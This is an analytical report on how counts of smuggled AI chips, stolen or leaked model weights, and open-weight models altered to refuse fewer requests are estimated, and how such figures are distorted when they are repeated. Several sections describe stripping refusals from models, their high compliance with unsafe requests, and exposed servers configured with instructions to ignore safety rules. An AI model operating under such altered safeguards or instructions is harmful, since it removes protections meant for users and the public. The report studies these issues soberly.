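| Prevalence | Harmless repositories flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Share correct |
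|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

If a second scanner removed 96% of the false positives in the first row and kept every correct flag, about 400 false positives would remain alongside the 95 hostile repositories, so about four out of five flags would still be wrong.

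The same prevalence would mean about 141 hostile repositories among the 1.41 million that Protect AI scanned. Even if Protect AI had flagged all of them, they would make up under 0.3% of its 51,700 flagged models. The true prevalence is unknown, however, and the share could be much higher.

Flags from a scanner like the one in the first row would be a very poor basis for estimating how many hostile models exist, but the scanner would still be useful. Only five of the roughly 990,000 unflagged repositories would be hostile, about 1 in 200,000, so a cautious user could cut the risk about twentyfold by avoiding flagged files.

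### Models altered to refuse less

Developers usually train a model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. When they publish the weights, other people can alter them to remove most of these refusals, and many then upload the altered versions. Researchers have tried several ways to count these models.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", and kept 8,608 repositories after excluding models that don't generate text. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security firm 10a Labs used a longer list that included Chinese and Japanese terms, searched the accounts of 15 prolific uploaders, and had GPT-5 sort the results. 10a Labs also cites an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) by Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, which started from a small set of altered models and used the connections between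 models to find others. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a count of "abliterated" models, which have been altered in one common way.

| Source | Period or date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | About 11,000 models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 repositories, of which 3,471 are original altered models |
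| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 models with one label |

The last figure is the most recent, but it is among the lowest because it covers only one label. The number of altered models had not fallen.

A search by name finds too many models because the words have other uses. "Roleplay" also describes models for writing stories, whose makers may not have altered the models' refusals. A model that detects unsafe requests may have "unsafe" in its description. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the 17,727 repositories that 10a Labs found as irrelevant, though 10a Labs did not have people check these decisions. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were irrelevant, about 6,000 would remain, but the two searches used different terms and filters, so this only indicates how large the error could be.

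Copies inflate the totals further. About two-thirds of the 12,360 repositories are compressed versions of models already on the list, and another 178 are datasets. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed versions of one account's 192 original models. These copies make a model easier to run and harder to remove but add no new capability.

The same searches also miss models. Someone who alters a model can give it a name that doesn't reveal the change, upload it to another website, or not upload it at all. Takedowns can also lower the count. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 of the compressed versions disappeared from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded them could keep their copies.

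These counts have grown. Michigan Public compares its 6,000 models with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs found that production of original altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool automated the work in November 2025. The tool made it easier to produce many versions of similar models, so a tenfold rise in repositories does not imply a tenfold rise in what the models can do.

Use of these models also looks smaller when compared with ordinary models. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, while a single standard Qwen model had 38.4 million.

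Altering a model is not necessarily illicit. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people modify a model and pass it on, and they make up over 60% of the licences that Laufer and colleagues found in the site's records. Some other licences restrict harmful uses, so an altered model may breach its licence, but the word "uncensored" in its name isn't enough to show that it does.

### Willingness and capability

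Sokhansanj also tested whether altered models refuse less by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unaltered models. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. This is strong evidence that the alterations work, but the result can't be used to estimate what share of the 8,608 repositories work as advertised, because Sokhansanj selected models that already looked altered and favoured the largest and most recent in each family.

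The test also measured how often models complied, not how capable they were. A model counted as complying if it produced at least part of what was requested. The requests were for stereotypes, disinformation and content that would break EU or Chinese rules, as well as criminal instructions. Some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion, which makes sense if the alteration removes refusals and leaves knowledge mostly unchanged. A small model may answer a question about making a weapon but get the answer wrong.

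Repository scans don't count dangerous models, which would require testing what each model can do and whether it helps a user more than a textbook or search engine would. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, and 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion, small enough to run on a good laptop. Most of these models are therefore probably much less capable than the strongest ones, and one altered copy of a very capable model could matter more than thousands of them, although a specialised small model could be an exception.

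10a Labs also looked for software that uses altered models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated malware generators. This classification is better evidence of harmful intent than a model's name, but it doesn't show whether the malware works.

### Exposed model servers

Some researchers count models in use by scanning the internet for the computers that run them. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys searched for machines running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. The researchers found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries.

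That total covers 293 days of scanning, so it is not the number of machines exposed at any one time. The scanners detected 36% of the machines, about 63,000, only once. A core of around 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The scan might also have counted a home computer twice if its internet address changed during the period.

SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reported that the machines ran without the typical guardrails and monitoring. A stranger could use an exposed machine to write spam at the owner's expense. Almost half of the machines had models that could call other software, which might let an intruder do more than generate text.

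Most owners of the 175,000 exposed machines probably hold lawful copies of their models, because the most common models were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which are all open-weight. A stranger who uses one of these machines without permission may be breaking the law. But poor security does not make the owner's copy of the model unauthorised, so the number of exposed machines does not measure the number of illicit models.

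The researchers found at least 201 machines, about 0.1%, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher because the instructions on many machines weren't visible. The owners of the 201 machines may still have obtained their models lawfully. Someone running stolen weights would have good reason to keep the server closed to the public, and this kind of scan would then miss it.

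## Reports of leaked and stolen weights

Most of what outsiders know about stolen weights comes from leakers who post files publicly and from companies that report break-ins. These sources can confirm particular incidents but not the total number of illicit copies.

### Why an inventory check misses a copied file

Suppose a developer has three authorised copies of a model and somebody secretly makes a fourth. An inventory check would still find the three expected copies, so the inventory difference would be zero. If a thief had instead taken one of three chips, the same check would have found only two.

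Model weights are also easy to copy. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026). At 4 bits per weight, the files would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the weights. The number of chips therefore limits how many people could run such a model at a useful speed, but not how many could store it.

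Incidents, leaked models and copies in circulation are also easy to confuse. Suppose a thief breaks into a company once, copies two models and gives each of them to five other people:

| Quantity | Number in the example | What outsiders can know |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | A minimum, from the incidents that become public |
| Models leaked | 2 | A minimum, if the victim discloses what the thief took |
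| Copies in circulation | 12 | Only the copies that somebody posts or investigators find |

The number of copies could rise from 12 to 1,000 by the next day without a new incident, or fall to three without anyone else noticing if most of the holders deleted their files.

### LLaMA and miqu

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, on terms that banned commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, said it would keep sharing the models with researchers, and sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies.

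This was one incident involving four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The number of copies is unknown because the files spread through BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, and no central server had a record of how many people had them. Meta's requests could remove links and public copies, but not the files on people's own computers.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers were much like those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

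Both leaks became known because the leaker published the files. A spy or competitor who wanted to use the weights privately would have no reason to publish them, so these cases are a poor guide to how most thefts happen. Re-uploads on model-sharing sites have the same limitation, since they show only the copies people chose to make public.

### The Fireworks breaches

In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody had used its internal credentials without permission. On 24 October, intruders also reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

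On 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are credentials such as passwords and access keys.

The meaning of "incomplete" is unclear. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes unfinished model weights, which suggests snapshots saved during training. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) uses a word closer to "incomplete", which could also mean that some files were missing. The difference matters because a snapshot from late in training usually works nearly as well as the finished model, while half of a model's files may be useless.

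Fireworks has not published the number of models or named their owners. Many were probably customers' own versions of open-weight models, since running and adapting those is a large part of its business. Taking them would still be theft, because a company that trains an open-weight model on its private data has not agreed to share the result. But the loss would be much smaller than if a leading developer's unpublished model were stolen.

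Fireworks disclosed the theft on 9 November, a month after its first notice had reported no sign that model data had leaked. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still repeating the earlier finding on 7 November, and anyone who compiled a list of weight thefts that day would have left Fireworks out.

The breaches also led to several announcements that could be miscounted as separate weight thefts. Notion, which makes workplace software, reported that intruders might have accessed its customers' data through Fireworks, and Uber confirmed the theft of driving-licence data. The coding company Cursor lost records of coding sessions, archived code and credentials, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. None of these companies is known to have lost weights.

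Claims Journal also reports that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. That figure can't be converted into a number of models, because developers often split one large model into dozens of files and a dataset can consist of thousands.

At least 14 AI platforms, including Fireworks, reported security incidents between October and early November, according to a count by the security firm Wiz that Infobae describes. In several cases the attackers were looking for keys that would let them use AI models at someone else's expense. The incidents are good evidence that criminals were targeting AI companies, but the count does not measure thefts of weights.

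Hugging Face had reported a break-in of its own that July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to internal datasets and credentials but reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Anyone can download those models, so copying them would not have been theft.

### Why no confirmed theft of a leading closed model is weak evidence

As of late 2026, no developer of a leading closed model (one whose weights are kept private) seems to have confirmed the theft of those weights. Some headlines suggest otherwise, such as the widespread reports in March 2026 of a "leaked" Anthropic model called Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that a wrong setting had made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. The documents described the model but did not include its weights.

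The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because thefts may often go undetected or undisclosed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself, usually in computer logs. Large developers also move weights between machines for ordinary reasons, which makes one extra transfer easy to overlook. RAND, an American research organisation, recommended in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A company that does find a theft may prefer not to disclose it.

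Scaling up the known cases, as analysts do for smuggled chips, is no help here, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. The rate can show how much the silence is worth, though:

chance that no theft becomes known = (1 − detection rate)^number of thefts

These estimates assume that each theft has the same chance of becoming known, independently of the others. If that chance is 25%, the central rate that Epoch AI uses for chip smuggling, the probability that four thefts all stayed secret is 32%. If it is 10%, the probability is 66%.

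If the detection rate is 25%, somebody who initially saw a 50% chance that a single theft had occurred should lower it only to 43% after hearing of none. If the rate is 80%, the chance falls to 17%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for weights, but it seems likely to be lower than for chips, because chip smugglers have to move heavy servers and leave invoices behind.

Researchers have also shown that outsiders could get access to private models. In 2024 Wiz reported that its staff had broken into the AI services of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP as a security test. They reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). That figure includes datasets and code as well as models, and it counts what the testers could reach, not what was stolen. Wiz told the companies, which fixed the problems.

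### Access, imitation and licence breaches

People often describe other kinds of misuse as model theft, although only some of them involve holding the developer's weights:

| Case | Does the person hold the developer's weights? | Is it illicit? |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked copy of the original LLaMA | Yes | Yes, unless Meta had approved the holder |
| A product built on an open-weight model without saying so | Yes, usually in altered form | Depends on the licence and any private agreement |
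| Use of a hosted model with a stolen key | No | Yes, but as unauthorised access |
| A new model trained on another model's answers | No | Often a breach of the developer's terms of service |

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The licence did not make leaked copies of the original LLaMA lawful, because it covered only the new model. But the leaked copies mattered less once anyone could download a better model from Meta. A search for files named "Llama" would now find mostly lawful copies of later versions. Finding a copy of the original LLaMA would not prove a breach either, because the copies Meta gave to approved researchers were identical to the leaked ones.

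Licence breaches are also hard to identify from outside. When Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 in 2026, a developer found an internal name that showed it was based on Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. Cursor had not mentioned this, and a co-founder admitted that it should have. The case looked like a breach until Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, as Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports.

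Such arrangements will probably remain hard to judge, because models described as "open-weight" are released under a wide range of terms. For example, DeepLearning.AI reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence.

People can also use a closed model without permission and without obtaining its weights. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos to a small group of partners, members of a private online group accessed it using the access rights of a contractor's employee. Inc. Russia, relaying a Bloomberg report, says they gave journalists screenshots and a demonstration. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating and had so far found no sign that the group had entered its main internal systems.

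That was a serious failure for a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. But Anthropic could cut the group off by cancelling its access, which would not have worked if the group had copied the weights. A developer can therefore reduce the number of people with unauthorised access to a hosted model to zero, but not the number of stolen copies.

Criminals also sell this kind of access by stealing a company's keys to a hosted model and letting paying customers use it, a practice called "LLMJacking". Google found that this had cost some organisations more than $100,000 in a day, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

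Infobae describes two stolen keys that Wiz traced. One was used to send about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours, of which about 90% succeeded. The other was used to send about 1.7 million in 13 hours, of which more than a million succeeded. Together, the keys were used for over 1.7 million successful unauthorised requests, none of which created a new copy of a model's weights.

Distillation is the hardest case to classify. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities, but the developer's own training produces different weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale.

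Some commentators called this the theft of a model. If the accusation is right, the companies took something valuable and probably broke Anthropic's terms, but they did not obtain Claude's weights. Counting their models as stolen copies of Claude would also misrepresent the danger, because an imitation may be much weaker than the original and may lack its safeguards.

The same incident can involve both stolen access and imitation. In October 2026 attackers broke into OpenCode, a coding tool that stored its users' keys for several AI developers. OpenCode called the breach a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. The charges are evidence that somebody used the keys, but they don't show whether it was to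 train a model or resell access.

### Export rules on weights

Export law can make a transfer of weights illicit even when the owner wants to make it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a licence requirement for closed weights. This was the first American export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

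News reports often treated the announcement as a repeal, but the formal withdrawal came only on 19 November 2026. For the 18 months in between, it was unclear whether the control on weights still applied. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, concluded that it had "effectively been removed". Morrison Foerster, another firm, noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not specifically addressed the control. A company that sent closed weights abroad in that period may technically have broken the rule, but it had little reason to fear enforcement.

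There is now no general licence requirement for the weights of powerful models, but the government has shown that it can impose one on a single company.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before making its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S.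 and Chinese AI Models*.

The letter treated access to a model as an export, an interpretation Mondaq calls novel. Under that interpretation, a French user who asked Fable a question on 13 June without a licence would have received an unlawful export, even though the weights had never left Anthropic's control. A count of "illegally exported AI models" could therefore include cases in which someone had only used a chatbot.

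The department did not publish either letter in the Federal Register, the official journal of American regulations. Someone searching published rules would therefore find no restriction on these models, and outsiders can't tell whether other developers have received similar letters.

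## How figures change between the estimate and the report

Most people see an estimate of AI chips or models in a headline, a speech or a government report, not in the original source, and each writer who repeats it can drop the unit, the range or the word "alleged". The best example is a claim about the chips of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

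### Fifty thousand H100s

On 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1, Alexandr Wang gave an interview to CNBC in Davos. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report. The transcription service GoTranscript quotes him as saying, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because they breached American export controls. He gave no source, and his customers competed with DeepSeek. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" online but gave no evidence.

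News coverage soon dropped the words "my understanding" from Wang's claim. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* kept them in the article but left them out of the headline. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned H100s, although he had no role at DeepSeek and was only stating what he believed.

Eight days after the interview, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published its own estimate. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) said the firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. The 50,000 included about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s, according to the report, which also said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. The matching totals suggest that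 Wang had heard some version of the same estimate, though nobody has established this.

If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the fleet looks like this:

| Chip | Number | Share of chips | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 41% |
| H800 | 10,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 41% |
| H20 | 30,000 | 60% | 4,500 | 18% |
| Total | 50,000 | 100% | 24,500 | 100% |

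Wang's version has five times as many H100s as this one and about twice the total computing power.

The table is only an illustration because SemiAnalysis's split is itself an estimate, and the number of H20s is its least certain part. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the figure of 30,000 H20s to SemiAnalysis, but some of those chips may still have been on order. If none had arrived, DeepSeek would have had 20,000 chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used this more cautious count and wrote that DeepSeek had at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s.

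The split matters legally because Nvidia could not lawfully sell H100s to Chinese companies, but could sell them H800s for about a year and H20s until April 2025. Unless DeepSeek bought H800s after the rules changed, only the H100s look illicit, and smugglers may not have supplied all of those. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, shared them with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and kept them in more than one place. DeepSeek could have rented some abroad, which lawyers generally regarded as lawful at the time. But SemiAnalysis also says that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably rented only a small share of the chips.

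### One training run and a whole fleet

DeepSeek had published a much smaller number. It said it trained V3, the model R1 is based on, with 2,048 H800s and about 2.79 million chip-hours, which is 57 days of continuous work. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) gave a fair account of what people knew that week. It reported this figure next to Wang's, mentioned the 10,000 older A100s that DeepSeek's founder had acknowledged, and said there was no evidence that the company had bought smuggled H100s.

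Both numbers can be right, because the 2,048 chips trained one model, while the 50,000 are everything that two companies could use. The training run would have needed about 8% of the computing power in the table. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* kept the word "Hopper" and the split by chip, but treated the size of the fleet as undermining DeepSeek's claim of cheap training. The same confusion affected the widely quoted cost of $6 million. CSIS points out that DeepSeek had clearly stated in its paper that this covered only the final run, not the earlier experiments.

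DeepSeek could still have lied about which chips it used, since using H100s would have meant a breach of American law. CSIS weighs this possibility against the design of DeepSeek's software, which works around slow links between chips. Slow links are the H800's main weakness, so the design is good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, though it does not rule out H100s as well.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained internal Nvidia records that contain the same number of H800 hours, and quoted them in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The records seem to repeat DeepSeek's figure, so they are weak confirmation at best. The committee also calls the H800s "export-controlled chips". The chips were controlled when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, but those that reached China before 17 November 2023 had arrived lawfully.

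### Sixty thousand in Congress

By April 2025, the committee, citing SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek held at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, up 10,000 from the earlier figure (Claims Journal, 2025). The additional 10,000 are evidently A100s, which CSIS includes in its list. Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions.

The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further. In a finding labeled "Illicit Chip Procurement", the committee wrote that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and that someone may have got around export controls to supply them. The Democratic members used the same label and sentence in their own release, the House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese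 AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

The label applies to all 60,000 chips, though "reportedly" and "may" appropriately signal uncertainty. On SemiAnalysis's figures, H100s would make up 17% of the chips, or 36% of their computing power if an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100. Most of the rest were probably bought lawfully. "Developed using" is also wrong, because High-Flyer used the fleet for trading as well.

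The timing made the mistake easier to make. According to FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, the Commerce Department restricted the H20 on 15 April, the day before the releases. Anyone who checked the list of restricted chips on 16 April would have found every model in DeepSeek's fleet, including the H20, although Nvidia could have sold the fleet's 30,000 H20s in China a week earlier.

Other writers changed the estimate in smaller ways. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* named all four chip models but gave no number for each, so readers could not work out the H100s' share. CSIS kept the numbers but stated them more firmly. SemiAnalysis had written "we believe" and "around", but CSIS claimed to have "evidence" of "at least" 10,000 H100s.

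FDD, retelling a Reuters report that the committee had cited, wrote that Singapore had arrested three people for violating American export controls, but the charge was fraud. They could be convicted of lying to a supplier without proof that their servers reached DeepSeek.

### What has emerged about DeepSeek

In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded. NDTV's headline, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, omitted this uncertainty, and the article's AI-generated summary changed "sought to use" to "uses".

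*Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, from Tom's Hardware, was more careful, keeping both "allegedly" and "unknown number" in its headline. It also reported Nvidia's reply that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither the official nor Nvidia published records that would settle the matter.

The later reports concern newer chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At about 2.5 H100e each, 4,000 Blackwells would have as much computing power as 10,000 H100s.

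It now seems likely that DeepSeek has used some chips it could not lawfully buy, as Wang suspected. But the Blackwells that arrived later are not evidence for his estimate of how many H100s the company had in January 2025.

### Equivalents, intervals and allegations

The 2026 estimate of smuggling to China is as easy to distort. Epoch AI puts the median at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and dropping the word "equivalents" turns this into 660,000 chips. Epoch AI's median for the number of chips is 466,000, with a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000, so the shortened figure is about 42% too high.

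The gap between the number of chips and the number of H100e comes from the Blackwells. For 2024, when smugglers mostly sold H100s and weaker chips, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips and 159,000 H100e. For 2025 it estimates 280,000 chips but 480,000 H100e, because it assumes about half the chips were Blackwells.

Mixing units can also create a false trend. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate on the same basis is 169,000, about a fifth higher. Comparing the 140,000 with the 660,000 figure, which is not limited to 2024 and does not count chips, would wrongly suggest a nearly fivefold increase in a year.

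Leaving out the interval hides how uncertain the size of the trade is. The 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e leaves a 10% chance that the true total lies outside it, so a headline of "at least 290,000" or "up to 1.6 million" would be wrong. Epoch AI's own wording is a little loose in calling it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, since its interval leaves roughly a 5% chance of a total below 290,000.

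Lists of criminal cases lose other qualifications. The House committee's 2026 report includes these three:

| Case | Value in the committee's report | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | All the servers one company bought; prosecutors put a value of at least $510 million on deliveries to China |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hao Global) | At least $160 million | Chips that the accused exported or tried to export; about $53 million worth probably arrived |
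| Thai front companies | $170 million | 750 servers that the accused tried to order |

The committee mentions the attempts in the second and third cases, but describes the whole $2.5 billion as servers diverted to China. The three values add up to $2.83 billion. The deliveries with a specific value come to about $563 million, a fifth of that. That estimate is too low, because prosecutors also allege that most of the Supermicro servers went to China, which would raise the sum to at least $1.3 billion.

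The committee uses these cases to argue for the Chip Security Act and tighter rules on shell companies. Its argument that smuggling is a large, organised business holds for any of these figures.

### Eleven thousand copies of what?

Counts of models change in similar ways. For example, a scan for files able to run code apparently became a report of "malicious models". The House committee's 2026 report has a comparable figure for software used to reach models. The committee writes that people have "copied and modified" One API and New API roughly 11,000 times on GitHub. These free programs pass a user's requests on to many companies' models, and Chinese resellers use such programs to get around American developers' restrictions.

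The figure is probably GitHub's count of "forks". A fork is a copy of a project in another user's account. Making one takes a single click, and many users never change or run their copy. Somebody who forks both programs counts twice. The programs also have ordinary uses, such as managing a company's own paid accounts with several AI developers.

The committee reasonably concludes only that the software is easy to reuse. Citing the figure as 11,000 illicit services or 11,000 copied models would misstate what was counted. The report gives direct evidence of far fewer resellers. It names three operators, one of which supplies more than 70 smaller ones.

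The same report groups smuggling, false accounts and distillation under the heading "What China Must Steal". It uses "steal" broadly, to include conduct that existing law may not clearly cover. It cites Anthropic's figures of over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A reader who saw only the heading and the numbers could easily miss that nobody in this example had copied any weights.

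### Reading no proof as no smuggling

People who doubt the large claims can make the opposite mistake and overstate the evidence of compliance. The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025) reported that on 27 January 2025 Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work as an example of what developers could do with "compute that is fully export control compliant". Saleem's headline for the same statement, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*, appeared to clear the company. Ukrainska Pravda's *NVIDIA Calls DeepSeek's Chinese AI Model a "Remarkable Achievement in AI"* (2025), drawing on CNBC, went further and reported that Nvidia had said the chips DeepSeek used were compliant.

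Nvidia may well have said so, and it would have known about its lawful sales of H800s but not necessarily about resold H100s. Even a correct statement about the chips used for one model would not account for DeepSeek's other chips.

A finding that there is no evidence of smuggling can become outdated within a year. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. There was probably little of it, since Chinese companies could lawfully buy A800s and H800s, which were nearly as good as the banned chips. They lost that option when the US government restricted those chips too. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations were running by early 2024, and by the middle of that year journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks.

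Inspections can also miss smuggling. CSIS relays a finding by The Information that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who only compared labels with a list would not have noticed that the original servers were gone.

Some totals exclude smuggled chips because of how analysts calculate them. The sum of China's lawful imports and Huawei's production is the same whether smugglers brought in 1,000 chips or a million. Epoch AI's early ownership data worked this way, so its figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies was not evidence that smuggling was small.

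### A short form for reporting a figure

Most of these errors come from leaving out one of a few facts. The form below lists those facts and fills them in for SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek and for the security firm 10a Labs' count of altered models on Hugging Face.

| | DeepSeek's chips | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 50,000 | 12,360 |
| Unit | Hopper chips; about 24,500 H100e if 30,000 are H20s | Repositories, of which 3,471 are original altered models |
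| Date | End of January 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Coverage | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, without their A100s | Public entries on one site, found by search terms and selected accounts |
| Holder or user | Both companies have "access"; some chips may be rented | Uploaders; the number of users is unknown |
| Legal basis | US export law, which treats the H100, H800 and H20 differently by date | Each model's licence, many of which allow changes |
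| Evidence of illicit status | Anonymous industry sources for about 10,000 H100s | None from the count itself |
| Interval | None published | None published; nobody checked the automated sorting by hand |

A news report has room for the essential details. A report on the chips could say, "SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of several kinds, including about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China." A report on the models could say, "10a Labs found 12,360 entries on Hugging Face for models altered to refuse fewer requests, most of them compressed copies. It did not establish how many breach a licence or are dangerous."
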